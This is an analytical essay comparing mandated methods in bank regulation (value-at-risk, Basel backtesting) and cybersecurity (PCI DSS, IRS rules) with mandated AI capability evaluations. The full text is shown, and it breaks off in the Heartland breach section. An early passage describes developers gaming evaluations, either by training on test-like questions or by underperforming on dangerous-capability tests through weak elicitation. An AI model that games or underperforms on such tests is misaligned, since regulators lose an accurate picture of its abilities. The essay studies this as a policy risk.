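# Checkbox compliance in cybersecurity and bank regulation as a precedent for mandated AI capability evaluations

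## How a test becomes a legal requirement, and how it can outlast its validity

In May 2018 the payment card industry reissued its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS) with a rule that users change their passwords every 90 days, although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had advised against such rules in June 2017.

Laws, standards and contracts often require a particular way of testing, measuring or protecting something. A mandated method applies the same standard to everyone and lets outsiders check who has complied. Knowledge advances, but a rule stays the same until someone with the authority to change it does so. A frozen method is a mandated method that stays in force after good evidence has shown it to be invalid or inferior.

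Banking and computer security have decades of experience with mandated methods. Five cases are close enough to compare: value-at-risk, a measure of trading losses that bank capital rules adopted; PCI DSS; FISMA, the US law on the security of federal information systems; FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic products; and Dual_EC_DRBG, a compromised random number generator that NIST included in a standard. Lawmakers have now begun to require tests of what AI models can do, though these tests are new and change quickly. The older cases may show whether and how legal requirements could keep AI tests in use after they become outdated.

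### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Lawmakers care most about abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. In a simple test of hacking ability, testers set up a practice network with a known flaw, hide a file on one of the machines and tell the model to fetch it. They might repeat the attempt ten times and count the successes. A model that succeeds twice with bare instructions might succeed seven times when the testers give it better tools, more time and a few worked examples. Evaluators call this effort to draw out a model's abilities elicitation. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

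Even a well-run test measures what a model can do, not how dangerous it is. A model that can break into a practice network poses a different level of risk on a developer's locked-down servers than it does when anyone can download it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about capability assessments in general, and adds that developers have little guidance on how to incorporate the results into a wider model of risk.

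The case for requiring such tests by law starts from the fact that companies know the most about their own models and profit from releasing them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gathered arguments from public comments, and its *Required Evaluations* (2024) supports mandatory independent evaluation "where warranted", as a check on false claims and risky AI. One commenter argued that the market, left alone, would tend to reward lax audits. Another suggested that government might require developers to measure dangerous capabilities before they train or release models far beyond the current state of the art. Opponents pointed to the shortage of accepted standards and to cost, which a US Chamber of Commerce body put at hundreds of thousands of dollars for an audit. A legislature that requires tests before the field has settled on good ones must either leave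 the method open or freeze an immature one into law.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the European Union as the first to mandate evaluations of general-purpose AI. The EU's requirements for providers of these models began to apply in August 2025. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), regulators still lack methods for deciding when an evaluation is worth its burden.

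### From research to certificate

A method usually becomes binding in stages. Researchers propose and test it, and a standards body writes it into a standard. A legislature, regulator or powerful customer then makes the standard compulsory through law or contract. An outside assessor checks organisations against the text of the standard. Those that pass receive a certificate, which buyers, courts and officials rely on. Different people control each stage, and they work at very different speeds.

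Anyone with good evidence can change the research, sometimes with a single paper, but only the body that owns a standard can revise it. The PCI Security Standards Council, which five card companies founded in 2006, owns PCI DSS and issued no new edition between May 2018 and March 2022. Its *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) lists many new requirements that companies could treat as optional good practice until 31 March 2025.

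How quickly a legal requirement can follow new evidence depends on how it is written. US agencies often write rules that point to a standard published elsewhere, which is called incorporation by reference. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, an agency must name a specific edition and may not adopt later editions automatically. When the standards body publishes a better edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule, which can require public notice and comment and considerable staff time. Some agencies work around this by not penalising firms that follow the newer edition.

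NIST's guidelines bind federal agencies differently, through Circular A-130, a standing instruction from the White House budget office. Agencies are expected to comply with each new NIST publication within a year, and immediately for new systems (NIST, 2022). The requirement therefore updates with each new edition, without a new rule. NIST's digital identity guidelines also let agencies use an alternative if they document it and show that it addresses the same risks.

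A method can gain legal force without anyone ordering its use. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have suitable security controls, and following NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework qualifies (Choi 2025, *NIST's Software UnStandards*). A firm that uses its own method instead may lose this protection. The EU's AI Act does call for model evaluation, under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that this phrase gives almost no concrete guidance. Whoever writes the protocols will therefore in effect choose the evaluation method.

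Assessors cannot change the text of a requirement, but their interpretation of it determines what an organisation has to do in practice. Some assessors are private firms, such as the licensed commercial laboratories that certify internet-connected devices on behalf of regulators. *"Belt and suspenders" or "just red tape"?* (Mandal, Ami and colleagues) examines this arrangement. The issuer of a certificate can withdraw it, but the people who rely on it usually see only that it exists.

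Standards bodies should receive evidence that their standards are failing. For *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) audited three American security standards line by line and tried to report the flaws they found, but there was no clearly defined process for doing so. By the time they published, their efforts had led to one change to PCI DSS.

### Prescriptive rules, checklists and targets

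A prescriptive rule names the method to use, while an outcome-based rule sets a result and leaves the method open. IRS Publication 1075, the US tax authority's security rules for agencies that hold tax records, includes a prescriptive rule that staff must check every third piece of discarded electronic media to make sure the tax data is gone. Stevens and colleagues objected that this rule ignores storage size, so a small memory card counts as much as a large disk. An outcome-based version might require that nobody can recover tax data from anything the agency throws away.

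A prescriptive rule is much easier to check than an outcome-based one. An assessor with modest training can verify that staff examined every third disk, but verifying that no data survives anywhere takes skill, and the assessor and the organisation may disagree about the answer. Organisations under an outcome-based rule therefore have reason to settle on an accepted way of proving the outcome, which can become mandatory in practice even though no rule names it. The trade-off is sharper for AI because evaluation methods change fast and depend on how each system is built. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* calls prescriptive regulation in this field fragile and quickly obsolete.

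Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement while doing little to reduce the risk behind it. NIST says it never intended compliance programmes to serve as audit checklists, but all four compliance experts who worked with Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors go through the documents line by line. The researchers read three standards the same way, asking what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed every word, and found 148 problems. One of the standards, Publication 1075, allowed technicians to restore a backup after an attack without first checking whether the attacker had infected the backup too. It also left "significant change" undefined, so an agency could skip a review by deciding that no change was significant.

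Careless drafting is only part of the problem, because even a sound method can stop working once people have a reason to satisfy it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Open Risk Manual's *Goodhart's Law* gives a version in which any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces the popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, to a 1997 text by Strathern.

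In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) drew the corollary for bank supervision that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. He argued that markets, unlike the weather, change in response to forecasts. Banks with similar risk models and limits will try to sell the same assets at the same time, which changes the risk the models were estimating.

Required AI tests face similar pressure, though sometimes in the opposite direction. A developer wants a high score in an ordinary ranking and may train its model on questions like those in the test, but it benefits from a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. An easy way to get one is to put little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. A test method can also become outdated without any gaming, because the technology has advanced beyond it.

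### Three claims that a precedent has to support

Stories about bad rules are easy to find. One of them is a precedent for AI evaluations, in the sense that matters here, only to the extent that it supports three claims:

- People in the field knew that the method was invalid or inferior while the mandate was in force.
- The mandate helped to keep the method in place.
- The method crowded out something better, by taking money, staff or attention that the better method would otherwise have had.

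Known weakness is the easiest of these to establish, because it can be documented with a dated finding and a rule that stayed in force afterward. Stevens and colleagues also asked the four experts to assess 49 of the 148 problems their audit identified. The experts confirmed 36, judged 10 plausible and rejected three. One of the rejected findings was that Publication 1075 did not protect the names of a taxpayer's relatives. New York City's cybersecurity office encrypts whole tax records anyway, so the gap did no harm there.

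A weak method may also be worth having. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) acknowledges that current tests of AI agents give a directional signal, but argues that researchers overstate how valid and precise it is. Anyone who calls such a method inferior has to identify a better one that organisations could have used at the time.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the mandate, so it is hard to tell whether the mandate kept the method in place. Organisations hold on to old methods out of habit, to save money, or because their software has the old settings built in. Sometimes they all pick the same flawed method with no regulator involved. Regulation played no direct part in Daníelsson's example of portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting losses by trading futures contracts that was popular before the 1987 stock market crash. When prices fell, the institutions using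 it tried to make identical trades, the futures markets stopped working properly, and the crash got worse.

Good evidence for a mandate's influence would have to compare organisations under the rule with similar ones outside it, or the same organisations before and after the rule changed. Without such a comparison, the closest evidence is a rule that explicitly requires the worse practice. Stevens and colleagues thought they had found one in the IRS's requirement that passwords expire, which they believed forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made without it. Reading the requirement's text can establish little more than that possibility.

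Crowding out is even harder to establish, because it depends on what an organisation would otherwise have done with the money and staff time. Figures on the resources used for compliance are easy to find. One organisation in the 2020 audit had assigned a tenth of its workforce solely to compliance, and preparing for a single IRS inspection occupied New York City's compliance team and several technicians for about four months. But these figures don't show whether the staff would otherwise have done something more useful.

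*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of 40 security professionals, offers some evidence against crowding out. Only 10 thought that compliance programmes protected their organisations adequately against most threats, yet 37 reported that their organisations did more than the mandate required. One participant dismissed compliance as an effort "to make leaders invest in security". If that is true, a mandate can increase security budgets as well as use them up. The sample was small and self-selected, though, and half of it came from organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The survey therefore offers less evidence about organisations with tight budgets, where crowding out is most likely.

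*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) concludes that the common AI tests crowd out others. It sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks that the EU's AI Act covers. Most concerned bias, unreliability or hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. None tested the abilities central to a loss of human control, and a single benchmark supplied 96.4% of the bias evaluation. The count shows that the field was lopsided in 2025, but not why. The missing tests may have been hard to build, or developers may have built them and kept them private.

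Daníelsson raised a problem about financial regulation that underlies all of this. A decade without a crisis looks the same whether the rules or luck prevented one. Likewise, nobody sees the harm that a neglected method would have prevented until something goes wrong. In the 2022 survey, 21 of the 40 participants traced some of their extra security measures to a past incident.

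## Value-at-risk in bank capital rules

Several large banks began using value-at-risk (VaR) in the early 1990s to measure how much their trading could lose. In 1996 international regulators let banks use the same measure to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that its shareholders lose before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators want banks to hold more capital against riskier portfolios, so they need a way to measure risk.

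### What VaR measures

A portfolio's VaR is the smallest amount for which the chance of a larger loss over a stated period is no more than a stated level, such as 1%. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of £10 million expects to lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

Banks estimate VaR from past market movements, most commonly by historical simulation. A bank calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, and uses the fifth-worst loss as the 99% VaR. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that three of five large US banks used this method in its standard form. Other models assume that gains and losses follow a particular distribution. If it is the normal distribution (a bell curve), the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations.

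Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst x% of cases. To see how it differs from VaR, suppose a bond has a 0.9% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. A bank can hold one such bond, or two that fail independently.

| Portfolio | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.9% | 0 | 36 |
| Both bonds | 1.8% | 100 | 72 |

If a bond has a 0.9% chance of defaulting and a default loses 100, its 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. With two such bonds that default independently, the chance that neither defaults is 0.991 × 0.991, or 98.2%. The chance of losing at least 100 is then 1.8%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the VaR is 100. Two trading desks holding one bond each could both report a VaR of zero while the bank as a whole had a VaR of 100.

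Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. One bond fails in 0.9% of cases and loses nothing in the other 1.6%, so its expected shortfall is 0.9 × 100 / 2.5 = 36. For the pair, every failure still falls within the worst 2.5% of cases, so expected shortfall is 1.8 × 100 / 2.5 = 72, exactly the sum of the two separate figures. Expected shortfall does reflect diversification when it covers a narrower band of cases. At 99%, it is 90 for each bond and about 101 for the pair.

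VaR also doesn't measure how large losses beyond its threshold are. If a failed bond lost 1,000 instead of 100, the VaR of one bond would still be zero, but its 97.5% expected shortfall would rise to 360. A bank that has to keep its VaR low therefore has a reason to prefer rare, very large losses to frequent, small ones.

### The 1996 formula

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central bankers and bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees standards that national authorities turn into binding rules. In April 1993 it proposed a standardised way to measure trading risk, with the same rules for every bank. Banks asked to use their own models instead. According to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), the final text gave them that option, and supervisors in the Group of Ten countries had until the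 end of 1997 to bring it in. American regulators issued a matching rule in September 1996, according to *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US.

The Committee fixed a few parameters and left the rest of the model to the bank. A bank had to calculate its VaR every day, at 99% confidence, for a ten-day holding period, using at least a year of past data. Its capital charge was the larger of two amounts:

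capital charge = max( yesterday's VaR, m × average VaR over the last 60 business days ), with m at least 3

If a bank's VaR averaged £10 million over the previous 60 days and was £14 million yesterday, the charge would be £30 million. Yesterday's figure would set the charge only if it exceeded three times the average. Banks could also estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which made the charge roughly nine and a half times the average one-day VaR.

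Some banks objected that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee answered with a list of the models' main weaknesses, in the same paper that explained why it was adopting VaR. Large market movements happen more often than a bell curve implies. Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, so the past may be a poor guide. Models use end-of-day positions and so miss the risk of trading during the day. They cannot capture exceptional events, and many simplify complex instruments such as options.

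The multiplier was a crude safeguard, but it made a large difference. If losses followed a bell curve, three times the VaR would be about seven standard deviations, a loss that no bank would expect to see. But a multiplier helps only when the VaR is already roughly the right size. In the bond example, the VaR of a single bond is zero, so tripling it still gives zero.

The Basel text let banks use the standardised method instead of VaR. In December 1996, the Basle Committee (1996) reported that, in estimates based on several major banks' actual portfolios, internal models generally led to a lower capital charge. The Committee thought this was right, because the models recognised diversification and the lower charge would encourage banks to build good ones. For large trading banks, the lower charge effectively made VaR mandatory.

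### The backtest

A bank that calculates its own capital requirement has a reason to keep its VaR low. The Basle Committee's main protection against this was backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the procedure. Every quarter, a bank counts the days in the last 250 trading days, about a year, on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. Each such day is called an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

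The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the multiplier in the capital formula. The last column below gives the chance that an accurate model would have at least that many exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
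| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, and the bank must start improving its model immediately. The Committee allowed exemptions only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in how markets behave.

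A year of data is too little to tell a good model from a mediocre one. If a model's VaR covers only 98% of days, exceptions happen twice as often as they should, yet the Committee's figures imply that the model would land in the green zone in 44% of years. A model that covers only 97% of days would land there in 13% of years and reach the red zone in only 22%. Under a bell curve, that model would understate the 99% VaR by about a fifth. The Committee acknowledged the problem but chose the test anyway because it considered a clear but limited rule better than leaving everything to a supervisor's judgement.

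The test has other limits. It ignores the size of exceptions, so losses of two and twenty times the VaR each count once, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about the larger one. It also assumes that exceptions are independent. And it checks the one-day VaR, while the capital charge uses the ten-day figure. The Committee decided that a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a ten-day comparison to be useful, so nobody tested the ten-day figure against actual results.

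The penalties were small compared with the possible savings. If a bank reported half its true VaR and landed in the red zone, its multiplier would rise from 3 to 4, but its capital charge would be 4 × 0.5 = 2 times its true VaR, a third less than an honest bank's. The main threat was that the supervisor might reject the model. Even so, the backtest regularly compared the bank's estimates with real outcomes, and AI capability evaluations have no such check.

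### Criticism before the crisis

Critics published the main objections to VaR well before 2007, some before the 1996 rule took effect. In 1995 the analyst Tanya Beder applied eight common VaR methods to three hypothetical portfolios, and the results differed by a factor of up to fourteen. The Basel rule let banks choose among such methods.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have:

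- If one portfolio always does at least as badly as another, its measured risk should be at least as high.
- Doubling every position should double the risk.
- Adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum.
- The risk of two portfolios together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR has the first three properties but can fail the fourth, as it does for the two bonds. Expected shortfall has all four. Artzner's group suggested replacing VaR with expected shortfall in 1997, the year supervisors were due to bring in the VaR rule.

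VaR satisfies all four conditions when losses follow a bell curve or one of a family of similar distributions. It can fail, as in the bond example, when a portfolio contains bonds that rarely default or options that rarely pay out, and both are ordinary holdings for a large bank.

In 2000 Daníelsson argued that statistics from calm markets give little guidance in a crisis. The following year he and six other academics answered the Basel Committee's request for comments on Basel II, its next set of capital rules. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) argued that the Committee had ignored better available measures of risk. The paper pointed out that a portfolio with a VaR of $1 million might have a maximum loss of $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank could use options to move its risk past the 1% threshold, where it no longer affected the capital charge.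 Estimates from common VaR models could differ by a factor of five. The square-root shortcut was valid only if returns followed a bell curve and volatility stayed constant, and neither was true.

They also thought 99% was the wrong level, because a bank's losses exceed its one-day 99% VaR about 2.5 times a year, which is more often than banking systems collapse. This criticism applies more to the measure than to the capital rule, which used a ten-day VaR and tripled it.

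The academics, who ended their introduction with the words "Reconsider before it is too late," worried most that the rule itself could cause crashes. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and when the trade went wrong they all tried to get out at once. In computer simulations, prices fell further after a shock in a market under VaR regulation than in one without it, because the rule stopped bolder institutions from buying when others had to sell.

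Unlike the researchers who tried to report flaws in PCI DSS, these critics had a formal channel to the body that set the standard. The Committee asked for comments and received a detailed one from specialists, but when it published Basel II in 2004, VaR was still at the centre of the rules for trading.

O'Brien and Szerszen describe an earlier study by Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) of six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. The banks' VaRs were generally too high, which is the safe direction, but their exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. A simple GARCH model, which raises its volatility forecast soon after large market movements and lowers it when markets calm down, was at least as accurate as the banks' models. A regulator reading the study in 2002 could have seen that the banks' models reacted too slowly to a crisis.

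### 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, the banks' models passed their backtests easily. O'Brien and Szerszen used the daily VaRs and trading results that five large US banks gave to the Federal Reserve. Most of the banks had almost no exceptions before June 2007, and their average VaR was about twice as large as their results justified. This was partly because the banks counted fees and commissions as trading income, which offset some of their losses.

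From June 2007 all five banks had significantly more exceptions than the 1% their models implied, and the exceptions came in clusters. Over the whole period, though, the exception rate at four of the five was not significantly different from 1%. The models looked fine on average because years with too few exceptions offset far too many in the short period when a capital rule has to work.

How banks estimated VaR helps explain the failure. The five banks used between one and five years of past data, with an average of about three, and took about a month on average to add new data. In the summer of 2007, a three-year window consisted almost entirely of calm days. With 750 days of data, the 99% VaR is about the eighth-worst loss, so a single terrible day raises it only to what had been the seventh-worst. It takes several such days to raise VaR much. The Committee had warned in 1996 that a short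 window could produce a very low measure of risk after an unusually stable period.

*The Turner Review* (2009), the UK financial regulator's inquiry into the crisis, made the same point about the whole system. *FSA plans new capital formula for banks*, a risk.net news report, quotes the passage: "According to VAR measures, risk was low in spring 2007". Turner added that systemic risk may be highest when measured risk is lowest, because low measurements encourage people to take more risk.

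The losses far exceeded the capital held against them. The Financial Services Authority's *The prudential regime for trading activities* (2010) examined $240 billion of investment banking losses at 10 firms. Some came from complex structured products and others from much simpler holdings, such as government bonds. Firms' valuations of similar positions often differed by more than the capital they held against market risk. The Basel Committee later acknowledged that the capital requirement for trading "proved insufficient to absorb losses".

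Besides the flaws in VaR, the Financial Services Authority found that the capital rules missed some risks entirely and assumed that markets would always be liquid enough for banks to sell within ten days. In the crisis, many banks had to hold assets for much longer. A better measure of the worst 1% of ten-day losses would not have solved that problem.

It is also unclear how much VaR rules contributed to forced selling. If the rules had made banks react together, as Daníelsson and colleagues feared, the banks' VaRs should have jumped together as markets fell. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs moved together much more closely during the crisis, but they attribute most of this to a slow rise in all five. Two of the five barely adjusted throughout the period.

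Banks had an incentive to under-report risk, which made their value-at-risk figures less accurate. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2016) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions (days when losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk) in the next quarter, a sign that it was reporting too little risk. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain. The paper argues that banks did this to save capital, based on a point in the Basel rules at which the benefit of under-reporting jumps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it makes value-at-risk less reliable when supervisors need it most.

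### The slow replacement of VaR

The Committee's first response was to add another VaR. In July 2009 it agreed a package that the industry calls Basel 2.5. Its best-known element is stressed VaR, which a bank calculates in the same way as ordinary VaR but from a 12-month period of severe market stress. The formula applies the same rule to both figures and adds the results:

capital charge = max( VaR, m × average VaR ) + max( stressed VaR, m × average stressed VaR )

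Other new charges covered the risk that borrowers default or that rating agencies downgrade them. The Financial Services Authority expected the whole package to more than triple large banks' trading capital on average. Stressed VaR addresses the problem of calm data because it stays high when recent markets are quiet. But it does not account for the size of losses beyond the threshold, and the Basel Committee recognised at the time that the package did not fully fix the framework.

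In May 2012 the Committee proposed a deeper reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. (A bank's trading book is the set of positions it holds for trading.) The main change was to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall as the basis of the capital charge (Viegas de Carvalho, Pinheiro and Rodrigues, 2024, *The impact of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*). The Committee issued the new standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.34 standard deviations for expected shortfall and 2.33 for VaR. Expected shortfall is noticeably higher only when extreme losses are more common or more severe than a bell curve predicts, which is when VaR performs worst.

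The reform also replaces the assumption that a bank can sell everything in ten days with periods of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days, depending on the type of risk. For a portfolio exposed only to risky corporate debt, which has a 60-day period, the formula multiplies the ten-day expected shortfall by the square root of six, or about 2.4. So the new standard still scales risk by the square root of time, the shortcut that Daníelsson and colleagues criticised in 2001.

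Banks that use their own models now need separate approval for each trading desk. Their capital requirements also cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised method would give, which limits the savings from using a model. In 1996 a bank could use a model to get well below the standardised charge.

The new framework still uses VaR, but only for backtesting. Each desk has to compare its one-day VaR, at both 97.5% and 99%, with its results over the previous 12 months. The backtesting rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, still use 250 observations and the same boundaries as in 1996. Up to four exceptions are acceptable, and ten or more put a bank in the red zone. Only the multipliers have changed, and they now range from 1.5 to 2.

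Regulators kept VaR for this purpose because it is much easier to check than expected shortfall. A supervisor only has to count the days when losses exceeded VaR. Checking expected shortfall means comparing it with the average of the worst losses, and a year of 250 days has only about six losses in the worst 2.5%. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of expected shortfall for their five banks were imprecise during the crisis and understated the average size of the worst losses. *Risk Magazine Articles*, by a columnist who wrote about risk for the trade magazine *Risk* for more than 16 years, calls the switch to expected shortfall wrongheaded and potentially dangerous, but also identifies a possible benefit.

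Banks expected to start using the new standard in 2023, but the EU later moved the date to 1 January 2025, and in 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's market risk rules again, to January 2027. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority planned to start its version in the same month, and in July 2025 it proposed a further year's delay for banks' own models. American regulators published a proposal in July 2023 but had not finalised it by the end of 2025. Each authority worried that its banks would face higher capital charges than foreign competitors, so delay in one place encouraged delay in the others. At the end of 2025, banks with approved models in the EU, UK and US still calculated their trading capital from 99% VaR and stressed VaR, more than 13 years after the Committee had proposed to replace them.

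The higher cost gives banks a reason to welcome delay. Viegas de Carvalho and colleagues applied the old and new rules to a model portfolio, using market data from 2007 to 2019, and found that the new rules required sizeable increases in capital. The new risk measure was only one cause, since longer selling periods and stricter limits on credit for diversification also raised the charge. A dispute over how much capital banks should hold has therefore delayed a change in how to measure risk.

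### Did the mandate keep VaR in place?

While the rule was in force, both critics and regulators showed that VaR was weak. It is less clear that the rule kept VaR in use. Large banks chose VaR before any regulator asked for it, and they lobbied to use it to calculate their capital requirements. They had good reasons to use it, because it puts the risks of thousands of positions into one number that a manager can understand and lets a bank compare this week's risk with last week's. The banks' VaRs were too high before the crisis, but they helped to predict how volatile the next day's results would be.

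VaR was less useful for comparing banks, because each bank could choose its own model. It also performed badly in crises, the situation that matters most for a capital rule. A manager can still use such a measure to tell whether a desk is taking more risk than usual, but a supervisor cannot rely on it to decide how much capital a bank needs to survive a crisis.

Banks may have kept their internal use of VaR separate from its regulatory use. Twenty people who worked with VaR in Ireland and the UK, including risk managers, traders and regulators, gave interviews about it between January 2018 and January 2019. Most thought VaR had done what they expected of it inside the bank, and they treated the regulatory version as something separate. One trader had no objection to using VaR to follow changes in risk, but objected to regulators requiring everyone to use it. An earlier McKinsey review found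 that half of the banks it covered used different models for the two purposes.

If that is right, some common criticisms of VaR are too simple, because they assume that banks based their trading decisions on the number they reported to regulators and that a better regulatory number would have changed those decisions. The interviews are limited evidence, though. They cover two countries, took place a decade after the crisis, and come largely from people with a professional stake in VaR. One defence raised in the interviews was that most banks had not yet adopted Basel II when the crisis began. This is a poor excuse for VaR, which had been part of the rules for trading since the 1990s.

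The separation also weakens the case for crowding out, because a bank that runs a second model for its own use has not devoted all its money and staff to the mandated one. The GARCH model that outperformed the banks' VaRs needed only a record of each bank's past profits and losses, so cost is unlikely to have kept banks from trying it. It could not replace VaR entirely, since it does not show which positions cause the risk, and its risk estimates rose too much after single large losses. But a bank could have run it alongside its main model as a low-cost warning system.

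The capital rule may also have discouraged better models because a model that reacts quickly to market turmoil raises the capital charge when new capital is expensive. Daníelsson and colleagues noted that a VaR that doubles overnight could impose significant costs on a bank without a comfortable surplus. A slow model gives a steadier charge, so banks had a financial reason to prefer the kind of model that failed in 2007, although no one has shown how many chose their models for that reason. JPMorgan's change of VaR model in 2012 is a more visible example of a new model lowering reported risk.

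Some evidence suggests that the rule was not at fault. The five US banks in the Federal Reserve study used about three years of data on average, more than the required minimum of one year, and the longer record made them slower to react in 2007. Daníelsson and colleagues, by contrast, had complained in 2001 that the minimum had become the maximum in practice and that longer records gave better forecasts, which would mean the rule was holding banks to a worse method.

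The clearest test of why banks use VaR will come when regulators stop using it to set capital. Several people interviewed in 2018 and 2019 expected banks to keep managing daily risk with VaR and to calculate expected shortfall only for the regulator, because the new rules were too complicated for everyday use. One interviewee from the regulatory side expected the same and did not object. If banks do keep VaR after the capital rules change, its long use in banking will be due more to their own preference than to the mandate.

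## The payment card security standard, PCI DSS

PCI DSS comes from the card companies, unlike the bank capital rules, which public authorities wrote. Most businesses follow it because their contract with a bank requires it. The five companies behind the PCI Security Standards Council are Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB. The standard is meant for any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, from a corner shop to a company that handles payments for thousands of shops.

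### How the standard binds a merchant

A shop that takes cards needs an account with a bank, called its acquirer, which collects the money from customers' banks over the card networks. The card companies hold the acquirer responsible for the shop's security. Under Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa can charge the acquirer if a shop breaks PCI DSS or fails to fix a security problem. Acquirers write PCI DSS into their contracts with shops and usually pass such charges on to them. A shop that has never dealt with Visa directly therefore has to follow the standard or risk losing the ability to take cards.

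Each card company enforces the standard on its own network, and the Council imposes no penalties. Visa's *PCI DSS compliance information* describes Visa's enforcement. Version 4.0.1 of the standard, from June 2024, has twelve main requirements in six groups.

| Aim | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Secure networks and systems | 1. Install network security controls, such as firewalls<br>2. Use secure settings on every system |
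| Protect account data | 3. Protect stored card data<br>4. Encrypt card data sent over open, public networks |
| Manage vulnerabilities | 5. Defend against malicious software<br>6. Develop and maintain secure systems and software |
| Control access | 7. Limit access to people whose work requires it<br>8. Identify users and check that they are who they claim to be<br>9. Restrict physical access |
| Monitor and test | 10. Log and monitor access<br>11. Test security regularly |
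| Keep a security policy | 12. Support security with policies and programmes |

Each of the twelve requirements contains many smaller rules, many of them prescriptive. Under requirement 8, for example, a firm must lock an account after no more than ten wrong passwords and make users log in again after 15 idle minutes. The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* pairs every rule with a procedure for the assessor, who typically reads a document, interviews staff or inspects a setting.

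Card companies sort merchants by how many card payments the merchants take each year. Visa's top level starts at six million Visa transactions a year. Merchants at that level usually hire an outside firm from the Council's list of approved assessors to examine them annually and write a report on compliance. Most smaller merchants assess themselves by filling in a questionnaire.

The merchant chooses the outside assessor and pays for the work. *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), an investigation by the Minneapolis Star Tribune, examined how this arrangement had affected Trustwave, the largest assessor at the time. A former employee, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that he had completed about one assessment a week. Someone on a salary of $100,000 could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year by finishing as many reports as possible. Several people in the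 industry said that Trustwave sold cheap audits to win customers for its more profitable security services. Trustwave declined to comment.

An assessor that misses something has little to lose. A lawyer who specialises in data breaches told the paper that most assessment contracts limit the assessor's liability. The Council can put a poor assessor into a remediation programme and publishes a list of firms currently in one, but it doesn't disclose complaints or past sanctions. Trustwave was not on the list in April 2014.

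### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems processed more than 100 million card transactions a month in 2008. Trustwave assessed it as compliant with PCI DSS in April of that year. About two months later, thieves began copying card data from its systems, and they had taken nearly 130 million records by the time Heartland discovered the theft in January 2009. The company lost half its market value and spent more than $32 million on lawyers, investigators and settlements, according to the trade publication Bank Systems & Technology.

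Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, said that the compliance report was full of "glaring errors" and that the assessors had overlooked one of the company's data centres. But he also said that a correct assessment would probably not have stopped the thieves, which would mean that the standard itself was partly at fault. Carr had reasons to spread the blame, though the way the attack worked supports him on this point.

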